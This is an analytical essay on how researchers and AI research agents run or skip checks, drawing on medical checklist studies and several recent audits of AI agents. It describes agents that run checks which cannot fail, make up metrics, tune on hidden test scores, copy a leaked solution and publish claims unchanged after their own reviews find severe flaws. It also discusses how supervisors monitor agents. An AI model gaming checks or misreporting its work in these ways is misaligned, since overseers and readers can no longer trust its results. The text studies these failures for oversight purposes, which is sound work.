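Researchers rarely know these numbers and may guess them in their own favour. Mayo observes that people are often uninterested in finding flaws in ideas they like. Someone who is pleased with a result can easily decide that a bug is unlikely, so it helps to write down the reason for skipping a check before seeing the result. Researchers who count only their own hours will also skip too many checks, because a wrong result also wastes the time of people who build on it.

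### Three hard cases

Some researchers run every check on a list out of habit. This isn't box-ticking, because they act on every failure. They don't choose checks to suit the experiment, so they waste some time and can miss faults that aren't on the list. But the habit also protects them from being too optimistic about p. When a tool can run 18 checks in a second, running them all takes less time than deciding which ones to leave out.

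Another researcher skips the search for near-duplicates because the test questions were written after the model had finished training. This is careful, because the model can't have seen those questions. Other people can also verify this reason, and if some questions turned out to be older, the researcher would need to run the search after all. Lack of time is a weaker reason. It may justify skipping a slow check, but the chance of a bug stays at 20%, so the researcher should make a more cautious claim.

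The hardest case is an agent that accurately reports a failed check but publishes its claim unchanged, as some AI research agents do. The report is honest, and a reader who notices the failure can discount the claim, but someone who reads only the abstract gets no benefit from the check. The agent's checking was not careful, because the failure had no effect on its work or conclusion.

An agent can be right to keep its claim after a failed check if it investigates and finds a false alarm. With the numbers above, 4 of the 18 failures are false alarms. But the investigation also has to be a severe test. If one label shuffle gave a suspiciously high score, the agent could repeat the whole procedure with 20 new shuffles and see whether the average score is at chance. Writing that the high score was probably noise would not be enough, since the agent could write that whether or not there was a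 leak.

### Two meanings of genuine care

To say that a researcher or an agent genuinely cares about getting things right can be a claim about behaviour or about motives. In the behavioural sense, it means that they consistently check their work carefully, even when nobody is grading it. The claim about motives is that they check because they want to know whether the result is true.

To test whether an agent checks carefully or just ticks boxes, researchers could put faults into its experiments, tell it in half of the runs that nobody will grade its checks, and compare how often it finds and corrects the faults in each condition. They could also change which fault is most likely and see whether the agent chooses different checks, or let it discover a fault only after it has written an impressive report.

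Even if an agent found the fault in all 30 ungraded runs, it might still miss up to about 10% of similar faults, since an agent with a 10% miss rate would have a 4% chance of finding all 30 (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). It might also have done well because it suspected that someone was watching.

Evidence about motives is less direct. With a person, we might consider what they say in private, or whether they give up a publication over an error nobody else would have noticed, though fear of embarrassment could explain some of the same behaviour. An AI model's written reasoning is also weak evidence, because it may not describe what produced the behaviour. Researchers could look inside the model for a representation of being graded and test whether changing it affects how the model checks its work. This would help show what the checking depends on, but people could still disagree about whether that counts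 as a motive.

A good motive doesn't make a check informative. Mayo says that sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough for a severe test, and a sincere researcher who shuffles labels at the wrong stage will still miss a data leak. But she also thinks inquiry needs a desire to find things out, because people who want to learn are willing to risk being wrong. Motives could therefore help predict what someone will do in an untested situation. When deciding whether to trust a particular result, readers usually need to know only which checks the researchers ran and what they did about the failures.

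### The surgical safety checklist

Surgery provides some of the best-known evidence on what happens when a promising checklist becomes a requirement. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The checks included confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges.

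Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted one.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
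| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Compliance | Six safety steps all done for 34.2% of patients before and 56.7% after | Hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. One explanation is that some teams ticked the boxes without doing what the list required. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon who studies patient safety, argued something similar in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015). He said the main purpose of the list is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, and that this takes training and support which Ontario's hospitals didn't get. He also admitted to "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists. But Urbach and colleagues report that 97 of the 101 hospitals used some special programme or training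 to introduce the list, although the province didn't require formal team training.

Results from a Dutch hospital, cited by Urbach and colleagues, provide some support for Leape's view. After the checklist became compulsory there, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for the patients in those operations. But teams may be more likely to leave a list unfinished in an emergency, when patients are already at higher risk. Urbach and colleagues think such differences between patients probably explain much of the result.

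Ontario's patients also had less to gain. Their death rate before the checklist was already about half that of the eight hospitals, and 61% of their operations were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the earlier study. At that study's four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily be due to chance, but complications fell clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

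According to Health Quality Ontario's *The challenge of change*, Atul Gawande, one of the researchers behind the eight-hospital study, suggested that the Ontario study may have included too few operations, that they may not have been complex enough, and that three months may have been too short. The Ontario study was large enough to rule out the halving of deaths seen earlier, but not a smaller benefit. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. Results were similar over longer periods.

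The original study may also have overestimated the benefit. Haynes and colleagues compared the same hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced, without assigning it at random. They acknowledge that staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Having an observer in the operating room did not explain the improvement, but the teams without an observer also knew about the study.

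Results from individual hospitals suggest more than one cause. At one, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Better use of antibiotics is a plausible reason. At another, the share of patients for whom staff completed all six measured steps hardly changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The six steps can't explain that improvement, but better teamwork, the Hawthorne effect or chance could.

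We can't tell how much of the difference between the two studies comes from box-ticking, because Urbach and his co-authors had only the hospitals' own reports of compliance. Those reports are still a useful warning that a higher compliance figure doesn't necessarily mean more careful checking. The 98% figure counts operations where a hospital said it had used the list, while the 56.7% figure counts patients who received six specific safety steps.

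### Checklists at machine learning conferences

Machine learning conferences have introduced checklists too, mainly to get authors to report how they ran their experiments. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to complete a checklist when they submitted a paper and again when they prepared the final version. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that 34% of reviewers considered the answers useful for evaluating a paper. For many of the questions, papers whose authors answered "yes" were also more likely to be accepted.

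Careful researchers may write better papers, which would explain the link between "yes" answers and acceptance. But reviewers may also prefer papers with more "yes" answers, which would give authors a reason to tick "yes" whether or not it is true. Rewarding an AI agent for reporting checks could create the same incentive.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) studied a similar checklist at language processing conferences. After the checklist was introduced, reporting increased for eight of ten items, such as details another team would need to repeat the work, then stayed about the same over the following year. Of the reviewers surveyed, 17.0% found the checklist very useful, 59.9% somewhat useful and 23.2% not useful. These figures look better than those from NeurIPS, but the NeurIPS survey also let reviewers answer that they hadn't read the checklist.

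More recent NeurIPS instructions, reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), ask authors to answer each question "yes", "no" or "NA" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. The conference rejects papers without a checklist before review, and asks reviewers to consider the answers. Requiring a justification makes a false "yes" slightly harder to write, but an author can still write two plausible sentences without running anything.

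Better reporting can still help others find errors. If a paper states how many seeds it used and shares its code, a reader can calculate the standard error or look for a leak. But the increase in reporting doesn't show that the results became more reliable. To find that out, someone would have to rerun experiments from before and after the checklist and count the errors in each group.

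## Which checks AI research agents skip

AI research agents often notice what is wrong with their work and keep their conclusion anyway. In the largest of four recent studies, Fei and colleagues found that in 82.5% of 800 runs, the agent identified a severe flaw while reviewing its own work and didn't fix it before finishing. Agents also skip some checks entirely and run others in ways that guarantee a pass.

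Skipping a check and ignoring a failed one need different remedies. If an agent never ran a baseline, someone has to run one before anyone can judge the result. But when the agent ran the baseline, saw that it was broken and kept the claim, the evidence already exists and someone has to act on it.

### How Fei and colleagues labelled the runs

Fei and colleagues built 100 research tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. For each task, the agent received a summary of earlier work and an open question, but not the paper's method or results. Without human help, it had to plan a study, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, and write and review a report.

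Eight agents each attempted every task once. Six used Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting a model edit files and run commands. Their models were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other two were GPT-5-mini in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI, which are similar programs from OpenAI and Google.

Human experts read complete trajectories, wrote down what went wrong and grouped the problems into 45 patterns. A judge, Claude Opus 5, then examined all 800 runs, including the agents' files. It first described each problem in its own words, and a second pass matched each description to one of the patterns or to none. The table shows the patterns most relevant to checking. Many runs had several of them.

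| What happened to the check | Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never run | No strong baseline or proper ablation | 46.8% |
| Never run | No significance test or other measure of uncertainty | 51.9% |
| Run badly | Circular validation or reliance on shortcuts | 69.0% |
| Run badly | Self-review that goes through a checklist without criticism | 39.9% |
| Run badly | Self-review that misses a fatal flaw | 62.8% |
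| Run and ignored | Self-review finds a severe flaw, but the agent doesn't fix it | 82.5% |
| Run and ignored | Analysis mentions contrary evidence, but the conclusion ignores it | 60.8% |

The judge's instructions probably inflated these figures. They called for 25 to 40 problems per run, and an automatic check normally rejected any analysis that listed fewer than 28, or fewer than three about the agent's self-review. After a rejection, the judge had to add at least five more problems. Under these rules, a judge will find fault with almost any self-review. On average, the judge found almost 16 of the 45 patterns in each run.

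Fei and colleagues don't report how well the judge agreed with human experts on each pattern, and they are less confident in the labels for self-review and missing baselines. So the individual cases, which quote the agents' own files, are better evidence than the exact percentages.

### Checks that agents never run

In their appendix, Fei and colleagues define the missing-baselines pattern as leaving out strong baselines or proper ablations. The judge found it in 374 runs and raised it with reservations in another 163. But the paper also applies the label to a run in which the agent used its time badly and did not leave out a baseline, so these counts may include other mistakes. In that run, the agent had to estimate physical quantities in six sub-problems, and its score was the average of the six. One sub-problem scored −12.1 and pulled the average down to about −2. The agent correctly wrote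 that this was the main problem, tried once more to fix it, and then spent its effort raising another sub-problem from 0.38 to 0.79. This improved the average by 0.07, while halving the worst deficit would have improved it by about 1.

The 46.8% is therefore an uncertain estimate of how often agents leave out baselines. It could also be too low for experiments that need a baseline, because some of the 100 tasks, such as measuring how often research topics appear together in papers, don't compare methods.

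*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer examples, from an audit of an agent's attempts to reproduce 30 well-known machine learning papers. The agent was an unspecified version of Claude running in the researchers' own framework. For each paper, it received a written specification listing the datasets, baselines and expected results, so it did not have to work out which comparisons were necessary.

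The agent still skipped some comparisons with earlier methods. One of the papers introduced DDIM, a way of generating images that is supposed to be faster than an earlier method called DDPM. The agent completed only four of 12 planned experiments and never ran DDPM, so it couldn't test the claim. Another paper was about SimCLR, which trains image models without labels. The agent queued the baselines but never ran them, and then concluded that SimCLR did better than chance. The paper made the much stronger claim that SimCLR beats earlier methods of the same kind.

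Incomplete work was the most common problem in the audit, affecting 16 of the 30 runs. In some of these, the agent left out a dataset, which limits what the result can show but doesn't make it wrong. A missing baseline is worse when the whole claim is that one method beats another.

Agents also skip comparisons that take a few seconds. In one run that Fei and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.5 Flash simulated zinc levels in healthy and cancerous cells. It wrote in its report that healthy cells contain about 10 to 100 picomoles of free zinc per litre, but it never compared this range with its simulated healthy cell, which had 0.46. The simulated value was at least 20 times too low, which made the increase in cancer look at least 20 times too large.

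Another run contains a typical silent failure. Qwen3.7-Max evaluated weather forecasts on a grid with 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes. After an error message about mismatched dimensions, it corrected one half of the formula for the average error but not the other, which still divided by 121 instead of 240. The code then ran normally, but every forecast error was √(240/121) ≈ 1.41 times too large. For its main result, the agent reported an error of 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9.

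The code inflated every forecast's error by the same factor, so the ranking was still right and nothing looked strange. A small positive control would have exposed the mistake. Given forecasts that were all wrong by exactly 1 metre, the code would have returned an average error of 1.41 metres instead of 1.

### Checks that cannot fail

Circular validation means testing a claim on data or assumptions that already contain the answer. In one run, GLM-5.2 had to learn from noisy observations how a simulated system changes over time. Its program instead contained the exact equations that had generated the data, including a constant of 8.0. The program estimated this constant from the observations and got 8.004, but it used 8.0 whenever the estimate was close to 8.0. The forecasts had an error of exactly zero. The estimation step had almost no influence on the result, although it looks like a check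 that the agent had learned the constant from data.

Repeating an experiment doesn't fix a circular design. Claude Sonnet 5 built a simulation of 400 farmers to compare private buyers with cooperatives. It set payment reliability at 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, and also gave the cooperatives more stable contracts. It then ran the simulation with 60 seeds, applied a significance test and found that the two arrangements included farmers to different degrees. The repeated runs are evidence that the difference within the simulation isn't due to chance, but not about whether real cooperatives pay more reliably.

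Fei and colleagues excluded papers whose data weren't public, so many of these agents could probably have used real data. The label covers any reliance on unintended shortcuts as well as circular tests, so the share of agents that tested their methods on answers they had supplied themselves may be below 69.0%.

Statistical checks can be just as uninformative. GLM-5.2 compared different agencies' ratings of companies, using 17 ratings of five companies. Some pairs of agencies had only two rated companies in common, and for these the agent reported correlations of exactly 1 or −1. A correlation based on two companies always has one of these values when the ratings differ, because any two points lie on a straight line. The agent also calculated confidence intervals from the five companies, which made the results look more precise than such a small sample allows.

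An agent can also run a baseline without giving it the inputs it needs to compete. MiniMax-M3 compared a simple tree-based model with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, and reported errors of 5.95% for the tree-based model and 48.79% for the LSTM. It concluded that deep networks were unnecessary for the task. But only the tree-based model had received past values of the quantity to predict, from 1, 3, 24 and 168 hours earlier. The agent had even noted in a code comment that these values go only to the simpler model. It later found in its own analysis that the value from one hour earlier was the most useful input.

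In the audit by Yu and colleagues, agents weakened the experiment without saying so in six of the 30 runs (20%). One of these runs involved PEGASUS, a text-summarising model whose paper is about a special form of pretraining. The agent couldn't download the pretrained model, so it trained one from scratch on 50,000 examples. This version did much worse than two older models, but little can be learned about PEGASUS from the result because the agent had left out the special pretraining. In another run, all nine experiments with simulated robots crashed, but the agent still reported success on such tasks because the method had worked on CartPole, a much simpler balancing problem.

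At least one specification called for the agent to reduce the scale, using smaller batches and fewer passes through the data, so that the experiment would fit on a laptop's graphics card. The agent is at fault when it makes further changes that undermine the comparison and doesn't report them.

The 20% figure is also rough. With only 30 runs, its 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 39%. The framework assigned its labels partly by searching for phrases such as "from scratch", which can also appear in an honest report. For one of the six runs, the paper lists two possible faults but doesn't identify which one occurred.

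In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such faults by running controlled experiments on two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the underlying models could not have seen it before. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as whether a sequence contains exactly three triangles.

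To test for leakage, the researchers deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. With 20% mislabeled, even a model that has learned the rule perfectly will match only 80% of the test labels. A score well above that would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels, but neither system scored that high.

Both systems use the test data in a less obvious way, though. They run several experiments and use an internal score to choose which to report. Luo and colleagues found that this score takes test results into account and favours experiments that did well on the test data, even when their training or validation results were weak. This inflates the reported results, just as picking the best of several seeds does.

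The two systems also sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or made up their own data, without saying so in the papers they wrote. Luo and colleagues did not find that either system deliberately reported only flattering metrics. A system's choice of metric could depend on the order in which the instructions listed the metrics, and it sometimes replaced the metric the user had asked for. When the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets, they tended to take those with high published scores or the first few on the list.

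Agents can also treat self-review as a formality. At the end of one GLM-5.2 run, the field for the paper's weakest point still had a placeholder in it. In another run, MiniMax-M3 used a wrong formula to calculate the power of a statistical test and got 23%, while the standard formula gives about 8–14%. In its review, the model called this calculation the paper's strongest contribution and criticised a minor point that the paper had already qualified.

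### Checks that agents run and ignore

The clearest case of an ignored check comes from an agent's work on forecasting how much energy a building needs for heating and cooling. The agent was testing whether a small, interpretable model could replace a deep network on cheap hardware. It sensibly downloaded real data, split them by time and scaled the inputs using only the training period. It then compared two simple models with an LSTM and reported that the better simple model's error was 22.4% lower than the LSTM's.

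But the LSTM explained only 7.6% of the variation in energy use, barely better than always predicting the average. The agent noted that such networks usually explain over 60%. In its review, it wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and that the main finding was "therefore uninterpretable".

According to Fei and colleagues, fixing this would have taken one line of code. The agent could have retrained the LSTM or added the baseline requested in its own review, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one. It did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. The simple model may well be good, but beating a network that failed to train isn't evidence that it is.

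Stronger models do this as well. Claude Opus 4.8 simulated two mirror-image forms of a molecule and found an energy difference of about 2.0 kilocalories per mole, and exactly zero in a control simulation that should show no difference. According to the review, the control could only have given zero, because the program had used identical sets of 231 molecular positions for both forms, while individual energies varied by about 9 kilocalories per mole and one seed gave a difference in the wrong direction. The model still called the result "robust" in its conclusion, and an automatic scorer gave the run full marks.

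The judge was instructed to give no credit for naming a flaw without acting on it, so the 82.5% includes agents that disclosed the problem but left the headline claim unchanged. Some of them may have run out of time to repair the experiment, but they could still have weakened the claim by changing a few words.

Longer runs with more resources had a similar outcome. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, one about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

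Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had solved all the engineering problems on their own and proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, but they rejected these ideas after testing them on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or generated artificially. A test on so little data would probably miss a real effect, yet the papers presented the negative results as important findings.

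Kirgis and colleagues had instructed the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers, who never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

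Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. Neither bias explains why the agents changed so little after critical reviews, because that finding comes from the agents' logs, not from the final scores.

### What agents do well

Agents can check their work carefully. In a task that Fei and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 needed to know how fast a model would train. It first measured 14.67 seconds per step, which would have been far too slow. Instead of switching to a smaller model, the agent worked out that the first steps included a one-time setup of the graphics card. It measured again and got 0.10 seconds. It then repeated the test with real data, got 0.22 seconds per batch, and based its plan on the slower figure.

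The same run delivered no results because the agent started the training in the background and ended its session, expecting the software to resume it later. The system shut down before the training finished. It is therefore risky to judge a whole run by one good check, since the same agent can be careless elsewhere.

The audit by Yu and colleagues found no problems in 13 of the 30 reproductions. These included the reproductions of ResNet, the image classifier from the first section, and LoRA, a method for adapting large models with less memory and compute. Both supported the original papers' claims.

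Agents also rarely raise false alarms about their own work. The judge concluded that a self-review had invented a flaw in only three of the 800 runs, and even those were borderline. The true number may be higher, because a judge told to look for faults may tend to believe an agent that reports one. But if the count is roughly right, a flaw reported in a self-review is strong evidence of a real problem. Like the check in the earlier example, these self-reviews are useful, but nobody acts on them.

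Better models seem to invent fewer results. The judge found made-up metrics, tables or charts in three of 100 runs each for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. Ignoring known flaws was more evenly spread across agents, and was among the ten most common problems for seven of the eight.

None of the four studies measured how often human researchers make the same mistakes under the same conditions, so we can't tell from them how much more often agents ignore a problem they have noticed. Fei and colleagues write that a human who finds a broken baseline has to fix it before the paper goes out. That is good practice, but the earlier reviews of recommender systems and fluid equations found many published papers with weak baselines. The researchers who wrote those papers may not have known their baselines were weak, while the agent in the forecasting case had written the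 problem down.

### Why agents skip or ignore checks

Because the same patterns appear in all eight agents, Fei and colleagues argue that current models lack the ability to check their work, revise it and question their approach. But their experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. No model ran in more than one program, and all eight agents followed the same procedure, which ended with a non-binding self-review. A fault in that procedure would also show up in all eight.

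The most plausible explanation for ignored checks is that the review is not binding. The same model writes the review, and the system accepts the report regardless of the review. This explanation fits the forecasting case, where the agent had the right diagnosis and an easy fix, and the two NeurIPS studies, where the agents were free to answer a rejection with another caveat. To test this, researchers would need to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a rule that blocks the report until the agent has dealt with the flaw. Fei and colleagues say they did not test whether such changes help.

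Yu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they removed parts of their framework's checking one at a time. Removing the instructions to audit the results in depth lowered the average score by 5.5 points, from 44.2. Removing the comparison of numbers lowered it by 0.7 points, and removing the check of the code's structure lowered it by 1.6. This suggests that asking an agent to examine its reasoning helps more than checking whether the numbers look right. But the scores also varied much more without the audit, so some of the fall may be chance. The score measures the overall quality of a reproduction, so it doesn't show how often the agent acted on a failed check. Even with the framework guiding them, 17 of the 30 main runs had problems.

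Training that rewards only the final result could also explain much of this behaviour. If an agent is rewarded for a high score, it gains nothing by finding out that the score is wrong. Agents' behaviour when they can see a target is consistent with this. One agent had to learn the solution of an equation from data, but the task's instructions happened to state the exact solution. The agent entered that formula, never opened the training data and got an error close to zero. In another task, GLM-5.2 queried a scoring service 128 times and kept the settings that did best on the hidden test data.

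None of the four studies trained an agent, though, so they can't show that the reward caused this behaviour. The models come from several developers but have more in common than their rewards, including much of their training text. A proper test would train two copies of one model, reward only one for acting on failed checks, and compare how they behave on new tasks.

Another suggestion is that agents lose track of earlier instructions and results during long runs. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. Forgetting may explain this, but the researchers did not test it by comparing long runs with short ones or by reminding some agents of the rules. Forgetting seems unlikely to explain the forecasting case, because the warning and the claim were in the same report.

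Lack of time and computing power probably explains some missing experiments, but it can't explain them all. Yu and colleagues link most of the incomplete runs to programs that ran out of memory or time, and five of the six runs in which the agent weakened the experiment without saying so were also incomplete. Fei and colleagues gave all their agents fixed budgets and say they can't rule out this cause. In the two NeurIPS studies, however, both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use it.

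Models may also learn bad habits from published papers. A paper usually presents the final experiments and lists some limitations, but it seldom describes a failed check and what the researchers changed because of it. A model trained on many papers could learn to write a convincing limitations paragraph without learning that a serious limitation should change the abstract. This would fit the agents' habit of answering criticism with caveats, but none of these studies tested it. It also doesn't explain why an agent would omit baselines that its instructions listed by name.

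The best-supported explanation, and the narrowest, is that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 have access to the test results when they choose which experiments to report. Luo and colleagues found this by examining how the systems work, so the explanation doesn't rely on guesses about training or memory. A developer could fix the fault by hiding the test scores until the system has made its choice.

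It is unclear how far these findings apply to newer models. The two systems Luo and colleagues tested date from 2025. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw almost all the same failures, but in only one run on one paper. They plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The study of 800 runs used Opus 5 only as the judge. The agents in that study ranged from about 14 of the 45 problem patterns per run for Opus 4.8 to 18 for Qwen3.7-Max.

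## What a supervisor can observe and enforce

Agents often ignore their own reviews, so a supervisor, either a person or another model, has to notice when a check is missing or has failed and be able to stop the work. A supervisor who reads only the final paper may do no better than guessing. Supervisors find many more faults when they can open the logs and code, but they still have to know which checks the experiment needed.

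### From the final paper to a rerun

The table ranks four levels of access. Each level includes the ones above it.

| The supervisor has | What becomes visible | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The final paper | A missing baseline, a single seed, a claim that goes beyond the reported results | Checks that the agent reported but never ran, and failed runs that it left out |
| The code | A label shuffle in the wrong place, a wrong formula, a faulty data split | Whether the agent ran this code, how often, and what it did about the results |
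| The trajectory | Repeated attempts until one passed, a failed check that changed nothing, a number that no command produced | Silent failures whose output looks normal |
| A rerun of the code | Results that don't reproduce, or that disappear with new seeds | Faults that affect every run in the same way |

Luo and colleagues' experiments with mislabelled test data show why access to the code matters. No run that used the full test set scored much above the 70% or 80% possible with the wrong labels, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In these runs it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers didn't always say so. The logs of one Agent Laboratory run contained the reason for making up data, which was to train faster.

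Rerunning the same code usually repeats the same silent failure, as with the swapped colours in the first section, so a supervisor learns more by changing something before the rerun. To test how the two systems choose which experiment to report, Luo and colleagues gave them sets of five candidate experiments, then reversed the candidates' test results and left the training and validation results alone. Before the change, The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the best training and validation results in 82% of 200 trials, and never picked the one with the worst. Afterwards it picked that best candidate in 31.5% of trials and the worst one in 49%. Logs record which candidate a system chose, but the experiment was needed to show how strongly the test results influenced the choice.

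Reruns can be expensive. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine learning papers at an average cost of about $1,120 each, including computing. A supervisor could rerun a random sample rather than every paper. If 10% of an agent's papers contain results that don't reproduce, rerunning 20 papers would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of finding at least one of them.

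Outsiders often can't get this far, because most of the systems Ding and colleagues surveyed don't release seeds or execution traces. An agent's developer can normally save both, so the hidden faults in the table are mostly a problem for reviewers and readers.

### How much logs and code help

Luo and colleagues also measured how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of fault in AI-written research. For each kind, they collected 100 projects with the fault and 100 without it. The model judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

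| Fault | Found, paper only | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, paper only | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Choosing results by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The detector was right in 51.4% of cases with the paper alone, which is about chance, and in 74.0% with logs and code. Suppose 20% of projects contain a particular fault. A project flagged from the paper alone then has a 21% chance of containing the fault, barely more than the 20% for projects overall. With logs and code, the chance is 39% for a flagged project and 7% for an unflagged one. This is enough to decide which projects a person should look at first, but not to reject a project automatically.

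The improvement for leakage is probably larger than it would be in practice. The tested systems hadn't leaked data in this way, so the researchers planted the leaks by adding the test set to the training set in the code and editing the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers, and if they didn't, the papers contained no sign of the leak. The detector was given a list of things to look for, which a supervisor facing an unknown fault wouldn't have. Because the detector received the logs and code together, the figures don't show how much each contributed.

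The comparison of two judges by Fei and colleagues, also mentioned in the first section, points the same way. They measured agreement with human experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of decisions on which judge and experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction is important here because most of the 45 problem patterns are absent from a typical run, so a judge that usually answers "absent" will often be right. The judge that read only the transcript agreed with the experts on 84.6% of decisions. The reported figures imply that chance alone would give about 67%, so κ = (0.846 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.53. The judge that could open files and run code agreed on 92.1%, which gives a kappa of 0.75.

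Most of the difference came from problems the transcript judge missed. It found 63.5% of the patterns the experts had marked, while the other judge found 80.7%. Agreement among the experts reached a kappa of only 0.85 after five rounds of refining the categories, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with one of them.

### Finding altered claims in a long record

A complete record can still be too disorganised to check. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested this with a research system that saves the question, the report and any code at every step. They took 50 claims from its work on classifying stars and 50 from each of two other systems that had done the same task. They altered 25 claims in each group to make the results look better, then asked an auditing agent to find the altered ones. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.

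The measure is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged claims that were altered and R is the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, as the auditor, scored 0.965 when it had DiscoveryAgent's full record and 0.268 when it had only the report. It would have scored 0.67 by flagging all 50 claims, so it probably flagged very few when it had only the report.

Auditors did worse on the other two systems even though they had all the available files. One altered claim raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was in a separate file that the dataset summary pointed to. The researchers also deleted a warning that one system had used the same validation set to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this. The evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

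The researchers tested their own system against competitors, so other teams should repeat the comparison. They also note that the experiment measures whether auditors can find errors in the record, not whether the science is correct. If an agent accurately reported the score from an experiment with data leakage, the claim would count as unaltered.

In a second experiment, eight people had an hour each to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors. The other four also had the full record and an auditing agent to question, and found an average of 3.50. Of the 33 problems this group reported, 14 matched a planted error, and the rest could be real errors or false alarms. The groups are tiny, and we can't tell whether the record or the auditing agent explains the difference.

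### Why a missing check is harder to grade

Fei and colleagues required their judge to support every problem it reported with specific evidence, such as a log line, a file name or an exact number. If an agent shuffles the labels after choosing its features, a judge can point to the line of code that does it. But a check that the agent never ran, such as a search for near-duplicates, leaves no such evidence.

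Before calling a check missing, a judge has to know that the experiment needed it. For instance, an experiment doesn't need a near-duplicate search if its test questions are newer than the model. The judge also has to read the whole trajectory, because the agent may have done the check without labeling it as one. An agent that displayed ten images while fixing a crash has looked at its data, even if it never reports doing so. If the agent gave a reason for skipping the check, the judge has to decide whether the reason is good enough.

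The table of detection rates gives some evidence of this difficulty. Deciding whether an agent unfairly ignored harder benchmarks depends partly on what it didn't do. When given logs and code, the detector falsely flagged this fault in 42% of the projects without it, compared with 22% for leakage. The planted leaks were unusually blatant, which may explain part of the gap.

Agreeing on a list of required checks before the work starts makes omissions easier to see, because the supervisor can then compare the list with the trajectory, mostly by looking things up. Someone still has to judge whether the list is right for the experiment, but a list of ten checks takes much less time to read than a trajectory, and it can be corrected before the experiment uses any computing time.

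### Planted faults

A supervisor can also plant a fault, which means putting an error into an experiment on purpose to see whether the agent finds it. They might give the agent a dataset with duplicates across the training and test sets, or a baseline program with a learning rate of zero. The supervisor then knows which check the experiment needed, and can judge the agent by whether it removed the fault or withdrew the affected claim, rather than by what it writes about its checking.

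A supervisor can measure how often an agent finds a particular kind of error by planting examples of it in experiments. If the agent finds 14 out of 20, its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. The supervisor also needs experiments without planted faults, since an agent that reports a leak every time would otherwise get a perfect score.

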